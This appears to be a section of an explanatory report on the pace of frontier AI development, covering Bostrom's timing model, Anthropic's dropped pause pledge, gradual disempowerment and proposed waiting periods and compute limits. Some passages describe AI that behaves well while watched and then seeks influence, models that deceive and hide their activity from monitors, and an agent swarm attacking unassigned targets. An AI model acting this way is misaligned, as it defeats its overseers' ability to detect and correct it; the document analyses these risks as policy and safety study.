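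Wealth may not make countries or companies more careful if they are competing. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of falling behind can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a society is. A revised version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good reason not to stop all technological progress, but competing AI companies could still exceed the safest rate.

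### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

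$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research can reduce the risk, it may be better to wait, but people die in the meantime. A person with 40 years left to live has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains every year. The first year of research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which is well worth the wait. Once the risk has fallen to 20%, another year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5% that only just makes up for the deaths. On these assumptions, people should wait about nine years and then launch with a 20% chance that everyone dies.

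In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is also usually less than ten years. He expects the most useful safety research to happen once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. A race might produce the fast development but not the pause, because a company that paused would give its rivals time to catch up.

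Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and including them could justify a much longer wait. He says in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left this perspective out, and that choosing the best timing overall would require considering it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

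Even readers who accept Jones's or Bostrom's numbers can't use them to defend the market's pace. Jones and Bostrom both ask what speed would be best for people as a whole, and neither shows that competing companies would choose that speed.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

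On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same argument to *TIME*.

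Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models became available before longer laboratory studies were finished. Federal action on safety had also been slow, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.

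Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause. They also point out that the pledge was never unconditional. From the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards reached a threshold.

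Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A pause, they argue, would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report admitting high risk won't have the same effect. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If the problem is that no company can slow down alone, they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

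Even so, they came to see the new policy more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and set public safety goals. They would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it wouldn't fulfil, but they note that it still largely judges its own progress.

The change may soon matter in practice. The February policy sets a threshold at AI that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled by October, which is close to that threshold, although METR used a later baseline. The old policy would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once it reached a lower threshold for automated research. The February version only recommends that the whole industry make such a case. Anthropic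 had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

Anthropic's explanation closely matches the two-company game, but it is weak evidence that competition forced the company's decision, because a company that just wanted to go faster would have said the same thing. OpenAI also paused some of its training that August without waiting for its rivals, so a company can slow down alone for at least a short time.

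The new starting point may matter more than the loss of the word "pause". Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Two evenly matched companies that both follow the new rule could each wait indefinitely for the other to go first, whereas both could have stayed careful under the old one.

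## Would a gradual transition be safer?

It isn't obvious how much safer the world would be if companies or governments managed to slow AI down. The usual case for a gradual transition is that people could learn from mistakes while the systems were still weak. Researchers who catch a weak model deceiving its users can study why it did so before a stronger model does more harm the same way. They can also test a safety method on the current model, and the result will probably carry over if the next model is only slightly more capable. They would learn much less from the test if the next model were a thousand times more capable.

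A slow pace also makes it harder for one company or country to leap ahead. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A slow transition could also give lawmakers time to respond. The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, which is longer than a three-year transition but only about a tenth of a thirty-year one.

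Small steps are safer only if people learn something from each one. Twenty small steps with a 0.5% chance of disaster each add up to a 9.5% chance, about the same as one leap with a 10% chance.

### Losing control one sensible step at a time

Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, described in 2019 how one might still end badly. His essay *What failure looks like* starts from the fact that goals are easier to pursue when they can be measured. But a measure can improve without the goal being met. A police force, for example, can lower reported crime by discouraging victims from reporting crimes instead of preventing them. AI would make such shortcuts much easier to find, because it could try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improved the figures.

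For a while, people would notice the problem and choose better measures. As society became more complicated, they would need AI to help fix the problem too, and they would judge that AI by something measurable as well. Most people would be getting richer, so sensible observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks most people might never agree that things had gone badly wrong.

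The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. While people can still replace such a system, its best strategy is to be useful and look harmless. It would stop cooperating only when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack.

This is a serious problem for the argument from warning signs. If a trustworthy AI and one waiting for its chance would both behave perfectly for ten years, that record would be no evidence about which one you had. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he gives one reason for hope that favours small steps. Developers improve their models gradually, so they might get models with roughly the right goals before any model is clever enough to fake them.

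Christiano says these problems are worse when progress is fast, so they are not an argument for going faster. In a very fast takeoff, he says, they would still occur, but inside a laboratory instead of across the world. He would still be scared even if the world had several years.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that could happen without any AI seeking power or deceiving anyone. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people to function. People visibly steer these systems by voting and shopping. The dependence on human work is easier to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it.

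The process would probably start in the economy. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Once AI is cheaper and better than workers, each company has a reason to replace them, and companies that keep their workers lose business to those that replace them. Employers and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes human workers less competitive before AI can do the work.

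Wages could mislead people about how far this had gone. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Culture would lose a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume what is published, a harmful idea could spread without that limit. Many people would welcome the change at first, because an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most people can get from their friends.

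Finally, governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If tax revenue came from AI companies, and AI did the policing and the paperwork, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens, even if it continued to hold elections. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and tend to be less accountable. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The comparison suggests that strong institutions might survive the change if they are in place beforehand.

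A well-functioning government might be able to correct an unhealthy economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would protect living standards, but it would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. If people directed 95% of economic activity and AI systems 5%, and the human part doubled while the AI part grew a hundredfold, people would then direct about 28%. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

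The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything, and it is less convincing about who ends up in control. The AI companies will have owners, who will get the profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners would have to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because it would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. But power might become concentrated in a small group of owners long before that, because this would take less advanced AI. That concentration would be bad enough for everyone else.

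A slower pace would give people longer to notice all this, but it wouldn't change the incentives. A company that can save money by replacing its accountants with AI will do so whether that AI arrives in 2028 or 2048. Making each model safer wouldn't solve the problem either, since every AI involved might be doing exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs.

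### Damage that accumulates

Philosophers and AI researchers have usually pictured an AI catastrophe as a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and articles have made it hard to agree on basic facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrustful governments fail to work together while regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single problem would have been fatal alone.

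The earlier damage matters because it can make a later crisis harder to contain. Suppose a society has three independent ways to contain a crisis, each of which fails 10% of the time. All three fail in one out of a thousand crises. If years of smaller problems raise each failure rate to 50%, all three fail in one out of eight.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows that a crisis can spread globally, but most economies recovered within a few years. It is therefore little evidence for the hardest part of her hypothesis, that the collapse would be permanent.

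The pace matters more here than it does for gradual disempowerment, because damage accumulates only if it happens faster than people repair it. A country that loses 2% of its jobs to AI each year may be able to retrain most of the workers, but one that loses 20% in a year probably can't.

### Would people let it happen?

The main published criticism of both papers is that they describe little human resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe many feedback loops that make the danger worse but none that hold it back. They also pay little attention to the strikes, protest movements and political conflict that have often accompanied new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.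 Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled professionals, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform. The EU protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. Different societies would probably adopt AI at different speeds, so a permanent loss of human influence everywhere is harder to imagine.

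The votes against data centres in November 2026 support the claim that people will resist. However, local bans had delayed very few projects by then, and the Luddites slowed the spread of machinery only briefly. In Kulveit and colleagues' view, protest works because governments need the protesters, and AI policing could make it much weaker. So resistance seems likely, but to succeed it may have to come early, while strikes can still cause trouble.

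Resistance could itself also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect transformative AI. This upheaval could happen before such AI exists. A gradual transition would leave more time for such political conflicts to develop, but also more time for people to settle them.

### When do safeguards fall behind?

Christiano and Kulveit both describe controls that become less adequate as AI improves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what safeguards can handle:

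$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

The gap grows whenever

$$\frac{dC_{\text{AI}}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\text{control}}}{dt}$$

No sudden jump is necessary, and both curves can be perfectly smooth.

Suppose that safeguards can handle 100 units of capability and AI currently has 50. If capability grows by 50% a year and safeguards by 20%, the safety margin falls from 50 units to 45 after one year, 31.5 after two and about 4 after three, and disappears soon afterwards. The table shows what happens at other growth rates.

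| Growth in AI capability per year | Growth in safeguards per year | Time until AI exceeds the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 3.1 years |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4 years |
| 15% | 10% | 15.6 years |
| 15% | 20% | Never |
| 200% | 220% | Never |

Halving both growth rates only postpones the problem by about two years. Very fast progress would be safe in this example if safeguards improved even faster, which might happen if AI did much of the safety research. A slowdown therefore helps most when safety work continues at full speed.

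In the third row, safeguards start out larger than AI, so at first they gain more units each year despite growing by a smaller percentage. Their margin rises from 50 to about 62 over the first seven years, when people would have good reason to think safeguards would stay ahead, but it then shrinks and vanishes in the sixteenth year.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a growing gap doesn't prove that safeguards have failed, since there may still be plenty of margin, as there is for most of the first three years in the example. A constant gap may already be too large. There is also no common scale for measuring both quantities, and a single score could hide a fatal weakness, such as having no protection against biological weapons despite excellent protection against cyberattacks. The formula can show that smooth progress isn't automatically safe, but not how safe the world is now.

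### Do small accidents make people more careful?

Much of the case for a gradual transition relies on people responding to early failures, which they sometimes do. In November 1961, the drug thalidomide came off the West German market after it caused severe birth defects, and less than a year later the US Congress required drug makers to prove that new medicines worked. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own safety institute before the end of the year. The Hugging Face attack also led to training pauses and official inquiries within months.

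There is evidence for complacency too. Hot gas damaged the rubber seals on several space shuttle flights, but the shuttles came back safely and NASA gradually came to accept the damage. In 1986, a seal failed on *Challenger*, and all seven astronauts died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance", a term that *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI. NASA made reforms after *Challenger*, but it similarly came to tolerate pieces of foam hitting the shuttle, until foam damage destroyed *Columbia* in 2003.

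In these cases, people reformed after visible harm with a clear cause and became complacent after near misses. This is discouraging for AI because the most useful warnings would be near misses. Christiano adds that if developers are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to prompt a larger response. The first failure that everyone notices might then be too big to recover from.

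Other industries have tried to solve this by treating near misses as incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that security-critical sectors do this, and proposes that AI developers should have to report events that undermine their claims about a system's safety. For example, a developer that had claimed its model posed no unacceptable cyber risk would have to report that the model had helped a novice to create and spread malware. The paper acknowledges that developers could avoid reports by making fewer claims.

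Better incident reporting wouldn't help much with gradual disempowerment, which might never produce an accident. It could happen through steps that nobody would report as incidents, such as a ministry letting AI draft one more regulation.

### What would a slower pace change?

A slower pace would most reduce the risk from sudden failures of new and poorly understood systems. It would also make a single developer less likely to gain overwhelming power before anyone else could respond. These are strong reasons to prefer a slower pace, because such failures could be irreversible and leave no time for correction.

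Sienicki and Sienicki separate permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that happen without one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 30% chance that humanity never recovers from it, and a 2% chance of permanently losing control without a catastrophe. The total risk of permanent loss is 6% plus 2%, or 8%. If a slower transition halved the chance of catastrophe, the total would fall to 5%. But a slowdown that affected only the chance of catastrophe could not bring the total below 2%. Losses without a catastrophe would need separate remedies, such as protecting people's political power before their work loses its value.

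A slow transition could prolong some dangers. People can misuse AI that is far from superintelligent, so there might be more years in which criminals have capable tools and defenders don't yet have much better ones. Those extra years add to the total risk only if more advanced AI would eventually make the world safer. If it would make attacks even easier, delay would reduce this risk too, especially since slower progress would also give society more time to prepare before new capabilities spread widely.

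The effect of a gradual transition on rivalry between states is harder to judge. Two countries that remained close competitors for twenty years would have more crises in which to misread each other than if the contest lasted only two. A country slowly falling behind might be tempted to attack while it still could. More companies and countries would also have time to reach the frontier, and a mistake by any one of them might cause a disaster. But twenty years is long enough to negotiate a treaty and find out whether the other side is keeping it, and two years probably isn't.

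## Can the pace be set deliberately?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

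The 1,171 signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### What did the companies propose?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had assigned it. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

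He saw little point in a pause in 2023. Models were too weak then to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Current models do both, and he thinks even one or two more years of alignment research (work on making AI behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

His September plan had three steps, and training would continue throughout them. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

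*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a possible American law. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block them, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A company would have to wait before using a new model to build a better one, and would need stronger safeguards before reaching each new level of capability. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

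Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. It proposes limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman gave no numbers for the limits or the thresholds.

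### What did the companies actually slow?

| Company | What it slowed | For how long | What the measure didn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Other training and research |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Models already on sale |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Safety research, and work with older models |
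| OpenAI | Part of its training, in August | Two weeks | The rest of its training |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | OpenAI gives no length | Less capable models |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Models already on sale |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the extra time mainly to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei said the company would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports that Anthropic has also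 moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the November one. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra to 28 September. But OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents heavily in October, and the company has since developed GPT-6.2 Astra.

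Leads among American companies are rarely more than a few months, according to Amodei, so six weeks is a large part of one. But it is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before. If that is right, and all its progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, so Amodei didn't invent it for the essay. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose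 a fake pause. That is some reassurance against an outright lie, but the company could have given up little even in a real delay if it had other useful work for its chips.

### Capability thresholds

Under Amodei's proposal, an agency would decide which capabilities require which safeguards. If a developer lacked the safeguards, the agency could block it from training or deploying the model, even without imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the plan.

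The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity, OpenAI's measure of text prediction, alongside other tests. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them.

Perplexity could still help a regulator decide whether training may start. It has often followed fairly smooth trends, so the regulator might be able to estimate a model's score in advance. Hacking ability is harder to predict, and by the time anyone can test for it, the dangerous model already exists.

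OpenAI would make monitorability the main condition at the first threshold, since models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A developer would have to show that people could still follow what its model was doing. This is a sensible place to start, because most other safety tests are less informative if a model can hide what it is doing.

### Limits on computing power

A cap on the computing power used for training would be easier to enforce, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But better software lets companies do more with the same chips, so the cap would have to keep falling to hold capabilities steady. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, a company under a fixed cap could train with the equivalent of six times as much computing power after one year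 and 40 times as much after two.

A cap on training also wouldn't stop a company from using its other chips to run AI researchers, so it might do little to slow the software feedback loop.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period acts on the feedback loop directly. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it substantially. People would use the time to study the new model before using it to help build the next one.

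If one generation of models normally takes $T$ days and the wait adds $w$ days, the loop slows down by

$$\frac{w}{T+w}$$

The table assumes a generation takes 120 days, roughly three months for training and one for other work. It also shows the effect if AI later cut this to 30 days.

| Waiting period | Slowdown with 120-day generations | Slowdown with 30-day generations | Maximum generations per year |
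|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 32% | 26 |
| 60 days | 33% | 67% | 6 |
| 90 days | 43% | 75% | 4 |

These percentages are upper bounds, because people and older models keep doing research during the wait. If research goes half as fast with the older model as it would with the new one, a 60-day wait loses 30 days' worth of work and slows the loop by 20% instead of 33%. The 14-day wait doesn't slow the loop at all if the company would have spent its first two weeks testing the new model anyway.

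Waiting to use a new model has more effect as AI gets better at research. A company loses little by using last month's model if the new one is only slightly better, but it loses a great deal if the new one works ten times faster. As the time between models gets shorter, the same wait also takes up a larger share of it. This supports Amodei's comparison with the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

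A fixed wait also stops generation times from shrinking towards zero. By inference from Ord's result, this rules out a mathematical singularity, but not a fast transition. If each generation made software three times as efficient, four generations would make it 81 times as efficient in a year.

The rule would need careful definitions. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, or by improving the tools around an old model. Safety research is exempt from Anthropic's trial, but some of it also helps make models more capable. For example, an AI that finds mistakes in training data could improve both safety and capabilities.

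### Is it too little?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's trial is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then postpone disaster by at most 84 days.

Häggström's calculation is a convincing objection to the trial but a much weaker one to the proposed law. Amodei calls the trial a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The proposed legal waits would add 360 to 540 days over six generations. That is again an upper bound, but it is within the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

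Häggström's deeper objection is that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. He belongs to a group that wants AI companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. In June, Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with invented probabilities. Suppose the transition has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it but only 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic is sure to lead unless it stops, and stopping changes nothing else, then stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%.

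The answer changes if stopping might persuade others to stop. If a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping alone is worthwhile when it has more than a 57% chance of causing that halt. The required probability falls to 29% if Anthropic has only an even chance of leading the transition if it continues. The disagreement about stopping alone therefore depends heavily on how much a unilateral stop would influence others and how likely Anthropic is to lead the transition, and there is little evidence about either.

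Other critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei opposes even a pause because authoritarian states might build superintelligent AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. If every country paused, only the first reason would no longer apply. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and complains that he doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be made safe.

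The fund manager Gene Munster also expected little to change. In September, he compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles per hour instead of 200, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). He thought competition with rivals and with China would stop companies from slowing much more than that.

### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

A company that asks for regulation may want rules that hurt its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large laboratories can afford the lawyers needed to comply and will end up writing the rules. He adds that Amodei is very concerned with making AI trustworthy but not at all with the officials who would have the power to stop it. Hot Air argues that the outside evaluators have close personal and financial ties to Anthropic, so requiring evaluators everywhere would give Anthropic's friends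 power over its rivals.

Hot Air's evidence for such control is mostly insinuation, but few people outside the companies have the expertise to examine frontier models, and many of them know one another. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators could be government employees, which would reduce this problem if the government could hire enough of them. thezvi worries about weak oversight instead. He thinks that companies could game the risk reports and that evaluators have not received all the access Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

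The size of the models covered matters too. Amodei says the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Hot Air reports that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic would define a frontier model as one trained with $10^{25}$ calculations, whereas today's largest take about $10^{27}$. California and New York set the line at $10^{26}$. If the report is right, the draft would cover models trained with about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest, so smaller developers would have good reason to object.

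Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. He said that preserving a company's commercial advantage isn't a safety objective. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, argued that Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he really believes AI could end humanity. Sacks is criticizing Amodei's consistency, and Amodei's proposals could be good even if that criticism is right.

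A waiting period might hurt the leading company. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model 60 days before a rival finishes an equally good one. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait 60 days, both companies can start using their models for research on the same day, and Anthropic loses its lead. If every company has to wait, Anthropic keeps its lead. Dorsey's concern is therefore much stronger for some versions of the rule than for others.

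Competition law is another obstacle to a private agreement. Rivals that agree to delay releases may be restricting supply, much as a cartel does. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because each company can adopt safeguards on its own, and a law that imposed a waiting period wouldn't require any agreement between them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told companies to police themselves without a cartel.

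### What about China?

The proposed law would cover American companies only. Amodei says their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months and Chinese companies progress at today's American pace. If a 60-day wait slowed American companies by a third, the lead would disappear after 27 months. With a 90-day wait it would last 21 months, and with a 14-day wait about seven years.

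Chinese companies might slow down too, if they depend on copying American models. But the American lead may already be smaller than Amodei thinks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, although companies' unreleased models may be further apart. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities published a plan for AI that eventually improves the methods used to build its successors.

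Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking agreements with it. He thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

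In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sided with President Trump, who had said that a slowdown would help China and his political opponents. "We're not going to let that happen, sir," Huang told Trump by phone at a conference. As a chip maker, Nvidia also had a commercial interest in continued growth.

### Could anyone check?

Companies and countries are unlikely to slow down for long if they suspect their rivals of cheating. In June, Anthropic cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a global slowdown, and said participants would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company wanted a slowdown at all.

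A waiting period would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors can't see from outside which model is helping a company's researchers. Checking it would probably require access to the company's internal records, which is one reason Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification. These evaluators could look at what a new model did during its first 60 days. They would also need permission to publish violations, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's November report.

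International checks would be much harder, since China is unlikely to let American evaluators into its laboratories. Governments could watch for large data centres and track chips, but these methods are better suited to enforcing limits on computing power than a waiting period. Limits on computing power may therefore be the easiest rule to verify but have the least effect on the software feedback loop.

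### Would chips pile up during a pause?

If companies stop training but factories keep making chips, the first model after the pause could be much more powerful than the last one before it. People in the field call this an "overhang". Suppose a company's supply of chips triples every year. After a one-year halt in training, its next model could use three times as much computing power as the last one. If software efficiency also kept doubling every 4.5 months, the new model would have the equivalent of 19 times as much computing power. People would not see the intermediate models that might have given them warning.

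The effect is small for short delays. At the same rate, the supply of chips grows by about 13% in six weeks and 31% in 90 days. Developers can also use their chips for other work while they wait, such as serving customers and running experiments with older models.

A long halt might also slow the growth in chips, because companies would buy fewer if they couldn't train better models, though long-term computing contracts would delay this effect. The jump after a pause could be large, but it would mostly take AI to where it would have been without the pause. The world would have gained time for safety research but lost the chance to learn from the intermediate models it skipped.

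A government could avoid a sudden jump after the pause by limiting the size of each step. For example, it could let computing power for training double every six months and require safety tests after each doubling. This would be slower than lifting the ban all at once, so companies would have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

### What was binding by December 2026?

No American law set a limit on the pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic chose its own delay, release pause and waiting period, and could end any of them. OpenAI's pauses were also voluntary. The two companies' proposals for thresholds and the White House accord had no legal force.

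Some existing laws, such as California's SB 53, are binding but don't set a pace for AI development. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since the Commission can order providers to reduce risks, but the Act has no waiting period.

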